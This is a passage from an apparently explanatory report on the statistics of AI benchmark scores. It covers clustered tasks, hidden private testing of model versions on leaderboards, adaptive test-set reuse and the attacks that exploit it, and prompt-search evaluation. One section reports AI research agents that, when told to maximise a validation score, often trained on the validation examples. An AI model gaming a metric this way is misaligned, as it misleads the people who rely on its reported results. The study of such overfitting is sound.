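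The formula's good fit doesn't prove that problems in a cell share a source, because it fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variance. When Qiu gave every set the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the ordinary intervals had 99% coverage, so the extra variance had come from the changing mix.

The repository effect on SWE-bench Verified has a similar explanation. After Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the median r fell to 0.012, so much of the effect comes from some repositories having harder tasks. The company still has to allow for the effect because it doesn't know how hard the tasks in its own repository are.

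In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) group prompts that have similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. They estimate the number of groups from the models' results. On four sets of prompts designed to make models misbehave, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

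Those sets had only 36 to 64 prompts each and were often built around one weakness. The two models tested were small. Llewellyn and colleagues also found groups of similar texts in well-known benchmarks such as GSM8K and GPQA, but similar wording doesn't show that a model's results on them are correlated.

The corrected intervals are often narrower than the usual ones, even though the correction lowers the estimate of how much information the data contain. On one set, the usual estimate of a model's failure rate was 31%, with an interval from 22% to 40%. The corrected estimate was 26%, with an interval from 24% to 28%. The corrected interval is narrower because it describes the average over the groups already in the set and leaves out how much a new group might differ from them. It would be too narrow as a forecast for new kinds of prompts.

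### Forecasting for a new source

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use the example of children's test scores from several classrooms. Shuffling the classrooms, or the children within a classroom, doesn't change the probabilities, but moving a child from one classroom to another can. They call this property hierarchical exchangeability and prove that it is enough to make a valid prediction about a child in a new classroom. Their method gives every classroom the same weight, however many children it has.

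The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs at least 19 groups to give a finite 95% interval, and SWE-bench Verified has only 12 repositories. With fewer than 19 groups, the chance that a new group is more extreme than all the old ones is more than 5%.

A Bayesian model can work with fewer sources because it assumes a shape for the distribution of pass rates across sources. In the model that Bowyer and colleagues use, each source's pass rate follows a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), where θ is the overall pass rate. The model being tested passes each task from a source with probability equal to that source's rate. The within-source correlation r is 1/(d + 1), so a large d means that the sources are much alike. The number of passes within a source has a beta-binomial distribution, and averaging over the posterior for θ and d gives a forecast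 for a new source.

In simulations with clustered questions, only the Bayesian method gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Even the standard errors that Miller recommends for clustered questions gave intervals with the wrong coverage on small benchmarks. The comparison favoured the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model and prior that it used. When they generated data from other priors, its coverage was generally still no worse than the standard formula's.

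The same model also gives the uncertainty in a forecast for a single new repository. The standard deviation of the pass rate between repositories is √(r × p(1 − p)), which is 7.5 points when r = 0.034 and p = 79.2%. Even if the company knew a leader's average over all repositories exactly, it would still be this uncertain about the rate in its own repository. Most of the submissions Qiu studied had an r between 0.007 and 0.073, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 to 11 points.

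The company can estimate r from several models' results instead of one. Qiu found that the public results of three earlier submissions were nearly as good as ten for predicting how much a typical new submission's score would vary. He also found that giving each eligible repository the same chance of selection lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. The published score, in which django counts for almost half, may therefore be somewhat too high for a typical repository.

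### Tasks picked by hand or filtered for difficulty

A benchmark's makers rarely take every task they find. If they leave out a share W of the tasks, a model's score on all of them would be

(1 − W) × score on the kept tasks + W × score on the removed tasks,

and the benchmark measures only the first score. Suppose the makers leave out 30% of bug reports because they are too vague, and a model that passes 79.2% of the kept tasks would pass 40% of the vague ones. Its score on all reports would be about 67%. The kept tasks can be perfectly exchangeable among themselves, and nothing in their results would reveal the difference.

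In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) audited ten widely used benchmarks for tasks such as recommending products and retrieving documents. Seven of them left out between 20% and nearly 100% of the population they came from. When Li restored the missing answer options in one benchmark, two models swapped places on one measure of accuracy. This was the only reversal among 15 pairs, and it disappeared in a check that gave rare options less influence.

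Picking clear tasks tends to raise scores, while filtering for difficulty lowers them. Some benchmark makers have a panel of models try each question and drop those that too many models answer correctly. Li shows that a model on the panel can't gain from its own vote if it is scored on the same answers it voted with, because its vote matters only for borderline questions, and those stay in the benchmark only if the model got them wrong.

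Part of this disadvantage can be bad luck. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and a filter keeps only the tasks it fails, the model scores zero on the kept tasks but will pass about half of them if it tries again.

A filter can also lower one model's score much more than another's. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions filtered to stop models from guessing the answer from the options alone. When shown only the options, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used for filtering, chose the right one 20.4% of the time, while GPT-5.6 did so 51.5% of the time. One model's low score on filtered tasks is therefore weak evidence of how hard they are for other models.

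### Tasks whose date matters

The company's future tasks will all be newer than the benchmark tasks. The two sets can be exchangeable only if a task's date doesn't help predict whether the model will pass it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that some model families did substantially worse on programming problems published after their training data ended. The older problems or their solutions may have been in the training data. But the newer problems may also have been harder or chosen differently, and a split by date can't separate these explanations.

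A task's date can affect a model's score even when the task predates the end of the model's training data. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for different versions of software libraries. GPT-5.5's training data ended after the release of every version in the benchmark, but it did worse on the newer versions of functions that had changed. Its results on unchanged functions were steady. The study's explanation is that programmers had written less code with the newer versions by the time of training.

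Some benchmarks show no clear effect. *CompMat-Bench* (2026) splits 94 tasks in computational materials science into an earlier and a later half by the publication date of the research behind them. Six of seven models had pass counts that differed by at most two between the halves. The seventh passed 35 of the 47 earlier tasks and 29 of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two strongest models passed 45 or 46 tasks in each half, so their scores left little room for an effect to appear.

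If a task's date matters, an analyst can include it in the statistical model and treat only tasks with the same date as exchangeable. The forecast then depends on extrapolating a trend past the benchmark's newest task.

### Comparing models and predicting a level

These problems affect a forecast more than a ranking. Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of measurement, separates relative error from absolute error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that relative error changes the order of the things measured, while absolute error also matters when the level of the score is important. The choice of the top model therefore depends on relative error, but a forecast of its success rate is subject to absolute error.

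Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes a model's result on a task as a sum:

result = average over all models + model's advantage + effect of the source + effect of the task + remainder.

The effects of the source and the task are the same for every model, so subtracting one model's result from another's removes them and leaves the difference in advantage and the two remainders. A single model's score still contains both effects. In his simulations with clustered questions, the correct standard error of one model's score averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the usual one, depending on the clustering. *Who Gets Named* warns that applying the design effect to comparisons between models "would correct in the wrong direction", because shared prompts make those comparisons more precise.

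Shared difficulty therefore adds little to the winner's curse. In the earlier example of ten equal models, the winner's score was 1.6 points too high on average. Now suppose the choice of repositories adds an error common to all ten models, large enough to produce the design effect of 5.4. The standard error rises from 1.85 to 4.3 points, but the correlation between scores also rises, from 0.7 to 0.94. The part of each model's error that the others don't share still has a standard deviation of 1.0 points, so the winner's score is still 1.6 points too high on average.

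Image classifiers, like language models, tend to fail the same tasks. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Closely related models can be more similar still. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model, the choice of SWE-bench Verified tasks added about a sixth as much noise to the difference in their scores as run-to-run variation did.

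The cancellation is incomplete when a source suits one model better than another. Li cites a study of models descended from Llama and Qwen, two families of open models. On five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions strongly favoured one family among models with the same total score. Selecting questions with features that predicted which family would do better turned a near tie on two benchmarks into a gap of 6 to 11 points in either direction. Such differences do add to the winner's curse, because a model can come first when the benchmark happens to contain many tasks that suit it.

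The error that all models share is harder to correct because it doesn't show up in the leaderboard. If the 12 repositories happen to be easy, every score is too high, and so is the group average that shrinkage moves the top score towards. Testing a few models on other repositories could reveal this, but testing more models on the same tasks wouldn't.

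## Scores chosen from privately tested versions

A leaderboard also leaves out any versions of a model that its developer tested but did not publish. Premise 4 assumes there are none. Publishing the best of ten equally good versions inflates a score as much as choosing the best of ten equal models, by 1.6 points in the earlier example. Yet the public table could look the same as if the developer had tested only one version.

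No method that uses only the public table can correct for this hidden selection. Resampling the table can't reproduce a selection among versions that aren't in it. Splitting the tasks doesn't help either, because the developer picked the version for its results on all 500 tasks, so its luck raises its score on both halves. The conditional method needs the score of the runner-up, which here is an unpublished version. Shrinkage would still work if the versions' luck was independent and the prior correctly described all of them, published or not. But a prior fitted to the public table describes only the versions that developers picked.

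### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

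*The Leaderboard Illusion* is an audit of Chatbot Arena by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 contests in which they asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 unpublished versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, as well as 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. Cohere is not neutral, because its own models compete on Chatbot Arena. But LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, confirms in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that developers may test as many private versions as capacity allows.

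The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained by choosing among its versions. The version of Llama 4 that did so well on the leaderboard was also not the one Meta released, as the blogger Simon Willison points out.

### How much of the gain is luck

The researchers originally estimated the gain at about 100 points, using a simulation. LMArena objected that this number depended entirely on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In the revised simulation, the gain from testing 20 versions is about 50 points.

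A more important objection, from LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many versions, its score is high partly because the version is better and partly because of luck, and only the luck makes the score misleading.

If all the versions are identical, any gain from choosing the top scorer is luck. With 3,000 votes per version, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. For 50 identical versions, *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculates that the top score exceeds the true score by 17.7 points on average, while LMArena found about 11 in its own simulation. The 17.7 figure uses √(2 ln 50), or 2.80, as the expected maximum of 50 standard normals. The exact value is 2.25, which gives 14.3 points.

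If the versions differ in true score, the shrinkage formula estimates how much of the best one's lead is luck. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The top scorer of 50 versions then scores about 47 points above the average version, and luck accounts for 6.3²/(20² + 6.3²) of that lead, which is 9%, or about 4 points. LMArena is therefore right that most of such a gain is real, at least in the sense that its voters prefer the chosen version. The ranking can still be unfair to developers who submit only one version. In another of the audit's simulations, the developer with the weaker set of versions ranked first because it could publish its best one.

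The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the two uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who publishes only the higher of two such scores will, on average, overstate the model's performance.

LMArena's best defence is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. The new votes played no part in choosing the version, so they dilute the excess in its score. If the old votes stay in the calculation, 3,000 new ones cut the excess roughly in half. SWE-bench Verified has no similar supply of new tasks, so an excess in a score there is permanent.

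### What the operators changed

The audit recommended that Chatbot Arena publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena made the milder promise that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the published score would count as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes.

The leaderboard is now called Arena, and its rules have become stricter in one respect. Under its 30 April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every model tested anonymously before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. Developers who offer a model on Arena before its official release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

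Developers may still test several versions, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Neither the April policy nor its successor, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets a fixed limit on the number of versions or requires anyone to disclose how many were tested. The practice is common. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, the site had run more than 300 pre-release tests by the time it had evaluated 400 public models.

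### How many hidden versions a lead could withstand

Readers of most leaderboards don't know how many hidden versions were tested and can't wait for new votes. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many versions a developer could have tested before its published lead over a competitor stopped being convincing.

Let z be the lead divided by its standard error. If a developer tested one version and it was no better than the competitor, z would exceed 1.645 at most 5% of the time. A developer that tested k versions had k chances to get a lead by luck, so the threshold must be higher to keep the same 5% limit. The size of the increase depends on how similar the versions are.

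Call the correlation between the scores of any two versions w, and the correlation between a version and the competitor b. Yang and Chen write a version's luck as the sum of three independent parts:

luck = σ × (√b × Z + √(w − b) × F + √(1 − w) × E).

Here σ is the standard error of a score, and Z, F and E are standard normal variables. All models share Z, which might reflect an easy draw of tasks. The developer's versions share F, and each version has its own E. The competitor's luck also includes Z, so Z cancels out of each version's lead over the competitor. The luck left in each lead consists of that version's E and a factor G, which combines F with the competitor's own luck. The model is called one-factor because G is the only factor the leads share, and it affects them all equally.

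The threshold has to hold in the worst case, which is that every version is exactly as good as the competitor. A weaker version would be less likely to get a large lead by luck, and if any version was truly better, the developer's claim to have beaten the competitor would be correct. In the worst case, the chance that the largest of k leads exceeds m standard errors of a single score is the average over G of

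1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − w))^k,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. For any given G the leads are independent, so the kth power is the chance that all of them stay below m.

As w approaches one, √(1 − w) approaches zero, so the versions have almost the same luck and testing 27 of them is hardly different from testing one. The table gives Yang and Chen's thresholds for 27 versions when b is 0.5. The last column converts them to points for a 500-task benchmark with scores near 79%, where the standard error of the lead would be about 1.8 points.

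| Correlation between versions | Threshold for z | Equivalent independent tries | Lead needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (one version only) | 1.65 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 5.0 |
| (independent leads) | 2.90 | 27 | 5.3 |

Testing 27 related versions requires the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on the correlation. The required lead varies much less, from 4.2 to 5.0 points, because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of tries.

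### The sensitivity curve

One can also run the same calculation in reverse, starting from a published lead and an assumed correlation, to find the largest number of versions for which the lead still passes the threshold. Repeating this for every possible correlation gives what Yang and Chen call a sensitivity curve.

Their main example is the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired ranking of publicly downloadable models. Its lead over the next model had a z of 2.61. The last column allows for errors in b and the standard error of the lead, because both are estimated from the winner's own results, which selection may also have distorted.

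| Assumed minimum correlation | Versions the lead withstands | With allowance for estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

With a minimum correlation of 0.56, the lead is convincing if the developer tested five versions but not if it tested twenty. With 27 versions and the allowance, the correlation would have to be at least 0.85 for the lead to be convincing. Yang and Chen measured 12 families of related public models, and the least similar pair in each family had a correlation between 0.57 and 0.79.

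The assumption has to be about the least similar pair of versions. The average similarity can be high even when one version is unlike the others, and that version gives the developer an extra chance of a lucky score.

### The correlation has to match the ranking

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of their scores on six benchmarks of very different sizes. To show how this affects the correlation, Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on two of the six benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 questions on 57 academic subjects) and GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems).

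With all the questions pooled, the typical correlation between two versions was 0.90. This figure mostly reflects MMLU, which supplies 91% of the questions and on which the versions nearly always agree.

The correlation between the versions' average scores on the two benchmarks was only 0.46. GSM8K has about a tenth as many questions as the other benchmark, so its score is noisier and contributes 91% of the variance of the average. The versions' results on GSM8K had a correlation of only about 0.40. Using the pooled figure would count 27 versions as fewer than 5 independent tries, when about 17 would be closer.

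Both figures assume that a new edition of MMLU would have new questions on the same subjects. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects, so that the mix of subjects varied, the correlation between the average scores rose to 0.92. A sample with many easy subjects raises every version's score, and MMLU then contributes most of the variance. As with the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, the right figure depends on which new tasks one has in mind.

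A higher correlation between versions is not necessarily reassuring, because an easy draw also raises the competitor's score and so doesn't add to the lead. For the leaderboard's top two models, resampling subjects raised b from 0.57 to 0.76. This raised the minimum correlation at which the lead would withstand 27 versions from 0.69 to 0.86, without the allowance for estimated inputs.

On Chatbot Arena, different versions get different users and prompts, so chance affects their scores almost independently, and each privately tested version gives the developer another chance at a high score. Yang and Chen estimated correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for five pairs of models from the same developer.

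### Most leads were too small to begin with

Yang and Chen then checked all 394 places on the first Open LLM Leaderboard where a model ranked directly above one from a different developer. The median z was 0.17, and only three leads passed the ordinary threshold of 1.645. The other 391 would lack statistical support even if every developer had tested only one version. Adjacent models in a table of 395 are bound to have similar scores, so these results don't show that the 10th model is no better than the 200th.

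With 27 hidden versions and a minimum correlation of 0.56, two of the three remaining leads were also no longer supported. The third pair's scores had a correlation of 0.87, which is outside the range the one-factor formula covers. That lead is still supported under a cruder correction, which divides the 5% by 27 and assumes nothing about correlation. On the leaderboard's second version, a lead with a z of 3.01 was still supported after every correction in the main analysis.

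Hidden selection therefore mattered for only a few leads on this leaderboard. But the audit examined which models were ahead, and a forecast of a model's success rate depends on how high its score is. The score can predict that rate poorly even when the model's lead is real.

### What the curve leaves unknown

The method can't estimate how many versions a developer tested, because a developer who tested 27 versions can publish the same results as one who tested a single version. Organisations submitted an average of six models to the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and about 3% submitted 27 or more, but these public counts leave out private tests.

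The minimum correlation is also a guess. In Yang and Chen's experiments, the correlation depended heavily on the training method. Versions trained to imitate example answers typically had correlations of 0.42 to 0.58, while versions trained on pairs of better and worse answers had 0.81. Yang and Chen have no measurements from the versions that leading AI companies test privately.

The guarantee also requires that the set of versions was fixed in advance. It does not cover a developer who looks at the scores and then builds a new version to improve on them, however few versions the developer tests.

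A company that wants to forecast a success rate can at least estimate a range for how much the score is too high. On 500 tasks, choosing the best of 27 equally good versions would make a score near 79% about 1.4 points too high if the versions' correlation is 0.86, and 2.8 points too high if it is 0.42. Real differences between the versions would reduce the excess. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers to report how many versions they tested and provide a record of how they fixed the set. Alternatively, retesting the published version on tasks that nobody used to choose it removes this excess, however many versions there were.

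## When the same benchmark guides development

Yang and Chen's guarantee requires developers to fix all their versions before seeing any scores, which they seldom do. A team runs its model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, looks at the failures, changes the prompt or the scaffold, and runs it again. This is adaptive reuse, the other practice that premise 4 excludes. In theory, it can do far more damage than hidden selection. It did little damage in most of the cases researchers have measured, but many of those benchmarks had thousands of tasks.

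### Fixed models and adaptive ones

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start with k models that somebody fixed before drawing the n tasks. The chance that any of the k scores is more than ε away from its true value is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

The formula includes the factor k because it adds up the chances of a large error for each of the k models. Setting the total to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k)/(2n)). For 500 tasks, this is 9.4 points with 173 models and 11.6 points with 17,300. The guarantee is very conservative, but it hardly weakens as the number of models grows, because k appears only inside a logarithm.

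The formula requires each model to be independent of the tasks. A model loses that independence if its developer has seen earlier scores, because those scores contain information about the answers. Blum and Hardt show how much a developer could extract with an attack on a benchmark of yes/no questions with hidden answers. The attacker submits k lists of random answers, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and builds a final list by taking the majority vote of the kept lists on each question. With 500 questions, the kept lists average about 51.8% correct, and the vote combines the small advantages of hundreds of lists into a larger one.

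The table below gives approximate expected scores for 500 questions. Every list in it, including the final one, would get 50% on new questions.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 60% |
| 500 | 57% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 58% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 99% |

The middle column shows the ordinary winner's curse, where the error grows like √(log k/n). In the last column, the error grows like √(k/n) until the score approaches 100%. Only the final list depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause the difference.

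### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by some margin η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the developer learns only that the new model was not clearly better.

The proof works by counting the possible histories of leaderboard feedback. A developer's next model can depend on the hidden answers only through this feedback. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the record can rise only about 1/η times, and a short list of when it changed and to what value describes the whole history. With k submissions there are at most 2^B possible histories, where B = (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η). Each history leads to one particular next model, so one could list, before drawing the tasks, every model the developer might ever submit, and apply the formula for fixed models to the whole list.

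With the best choice of η, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 submissions, this expression is about 0.28, or 28 points, which is too loose to be useful. However, k again enters the bound only through a logarithm, so the bound grows slowly as submissions are added. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(log k/n), even when the models are fixed in advance.

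A practical version of the Ladder reports a new top score only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two models. On SWE-bench Verified, that margin would typically be nearly 2 points, more than twice the median rise in the top score in 2025. The Ladder would therefore probably have withheld at least half of that year's rises when they happened.

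The Ladder's protection also depends on how many accounts one participant holds. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tasks that guarantees a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. There had been little overfitting (adaptation to chance features of a particular test set) to prevent. They suggest this is because researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

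### What happened on image benchmarks and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost a decade: CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new version of each test set, using images from the same sources and the original labelling instructions. All the classifiers did worse on the new versions. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and sampling error could explain about one point of that drop.

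They divide such a drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which reusing the old test set has inflated a model's score above its true score on that kind of image. The distribution gap is the difference between the model's true scores on the old and new kinds of images. Separating the two gaps requires results from a series of models rather than just one. Developers of later models had more opportunity to adapt them to the old test set, so if adaptation caused the drop, the later models' scores should have dropped more.

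Models that scored higher on the original test sets lost less accuracy on the new ones built by Recht and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the newest model fell by 2.9 points and a much older method by 12.5. Each point gained on the original test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new sets. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images, because they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

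The argument from slopes is weaker than it looks, because harder images naturally spread out scores that were close to 100%. The newest CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's didn't quite double. Adaptive overfitting could have contributed to the newest model's larger increase, but it can't have been large, or the ranking would have changed more.

Kaggle offers a cleaner test because it scores entries on one part of the test data during a competition and on another part at the end, with no distribution gap between them. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in over a hundred competitions, and Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, summarise the result as little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors had expected overfitting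 and were "deeply surprised". It adds that the public ranking during a competition predicted the final one remarkably well, even with thousands of teams.

One explanation is the similarity that Mania and colleagues found between image classifiers. A long series of small variations on one model overfits a test set much more slowly than the same number of unrelated models. Another explanation is the number of possible answers. The voting attack needs random guesses that are right half the time, and random guesses among a thousand classes are almost never right. Random changes to a program also hardly ever fix a bug, so this form of the attack would not work on SWE-bench Verified.

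These reassuring findings may not apply to SWE-bench Verified, because it has only 500 tasks. Arora and Zhang remark that machine-learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand examples. With 500 tasks, the chance variation in scores that a developer can exploit is about 4.5 times as large as with ten thousand.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the inflation directly. In each run, they drew new training, validation and test sets and trained one type of model with 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They then picked the best of the 30 models twice, once by validation score and once by test score, and compared the two picks' test scores. They did 30 runs for each pairing of eight model types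 and five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

| Benchmark | Average inflation, lowest to highest of eight model types (points) | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.1 to 0.2 | None |
| MNIST-1D (artificial signals) | 0.7 to 1.6 | None |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.2 to 0.9 | One neighbouring pair |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 | One neighbouring pair |
| RTE (logical inference) | 1.3 to 2.8 | None |

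The inflation was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images, and largest on RTE, which has 2,767 examples. The two pairs of models that changed places were at most 0.3 points apart. When each model in turn was the only one tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. A leaderboard can still rank models correctly if every developer tunes a little on the test set, but if one developer doesn't, its model will look worse than it is compared with the others.

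Fregonara and colleagues point out that for 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. That is less reassuring for a forecast than for a ranking, because averaging over many runs reduces the variation between them but not the inflation.

The experiment also tests only the milder kind of reuse. Random search picks all 30 combinations without looking at any scores, so the experiment is again choosing the best of k fixed versions. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) analyzed earlier tuning experiments and found no harm from overfitting to the validation scores in about 60% of searches. In a few cases, though, tuning left the model worse than its default settings would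 have.

### Why research agents overfit little

AI agents now do some of this tuning, using earlier results. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), agents running Claude Opus developed models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, receiving a validation score after each round. These scores stayed close to the scores on a holdout set that the agents never saw.

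The proposed explanation is that a good strategy can be described briefly. A second agent summarised the first one's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), for example by naming the network's size, the optimiser and the batch size. A fresh agent then built a model using only that summary and the training data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the new model's validation result was at most 5% worse than the original's. Whatever the first agent had learned from the validation set therefore fitted into 32 tokens, which can describe few of the peculiarities of thousands of examples.

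As in the proof of the Ladder, limiting the number of possible messages limits the number of possible models. The bound is loose because it counts every string of 32 tokens, even meaningless ones, as a possible strategy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 20 points.

A second experiment gave a better guarantee by telling the agents only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, they did at least as well on the holdout set as agents that saw the full score. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible feedback histories at the last improvement, and the basic formula gives an interval of ±4.7 points for 5,000 examples. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, it gives about ±15. On the five datasets where Bertran and colleagues calculated intervals, validation and holdout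 accuracy actually differed by at most 1.9 points.

The agents also overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents given a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the validation result at all 38 of these checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. SWE-bench Verified resembles this setup in one respect, since its tasks are public and developers can read the ones their model failed.

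### Leaderboards with more than one score

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, question whether the Ladder explains the good track record on modern leaderboards. That explanation assumes a single score with a single best result to beat, but leaderboards for language models often report separate scores for mathematics, coding and other categories, which readers weight as they like. A model that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting, so many more submissions produce informative feedback.

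They calculate how many tasks a benchmark needs to keep the best score accurate under every weighting. With a fixed number of categories, the requirement grows like log k. Once the number of categories is itself a sufficiently large multiple of log k, it grows like √k, which is as bad as answering k arbitrary adaptive questions. (A leaderboard that publishes exact scores is worse still, since keeping √(k/n) constant takes a number of tasks proportional to k.)

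Allouah and Duchi also adapted the voting attack to language models. Random guesses are of no use on hard tasks, so the attacker takes two existing models and submits routers, programs that send each task to one of the two models at random. The final router sends each task to the model chosen by most of the routers that did well. They ran this attack 250 times on the stored results of each of four benchmarks, with 32,768 routers (2,048 for LiveBench). They used two versions of the leaderboard. One showed only new overall records, and the other showed a router's category scores unless an earlier entry was at least as good in every category and better in one.

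In the table, a false winner is a final router that came first on the reused tasks but not on held-out tasks. The gap is the largest difference between the best published score and the best held-out score during an attack. The table shows the gap that one attack in ten exceeded.

| Benchmark | Gap, overall records only (points) | Gap, category scores (points) | False winners, overall records only | False winners, category scores |
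|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

None of the final routers came first on the held-out tasks. Category scores made the attack much more effective, but it often succeeded without them, so publishing only the records does not reliably stop a determined attacker.

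Ordinary developers don't submit 32,768 random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. On SWE-bench Verified, however, a developer wouldn't need such an attack, because they can use the same data as Xu and colleagues, who had every entry's result on every task. A router that sends each of the 500 tasks to whichever of two entries passed it would score higher than both, unless one had passed everything the other did. On new tasks, it might do no better than choosing between them at random.

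### Searching for a better prompt

For language models, the commonest form of tuning leaves the model alone and changes the prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ask what a score means after an automatic search for prompts. It could describe the prompt that happened to win. They argue for a different target, the expected result of the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying:

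θ(B) = average score on a new task of the prompt that the search returns,

where B is the search budget and the average also covers the luck of the search and of the tasks it used. A company that plans to tune a model on its own examples needs this number, because it will get whatever prompt its own search returns.

The SIREN method starts after the search has produced its final shortlist of prompts. It needs tasks that the search did not use, which it splits at random into two halves. It uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the weighted choice, then averages the results of ten such splits. To get an interval, it reweights the tasks at random many times, allowing for each task's influence on both the weights and the scores.

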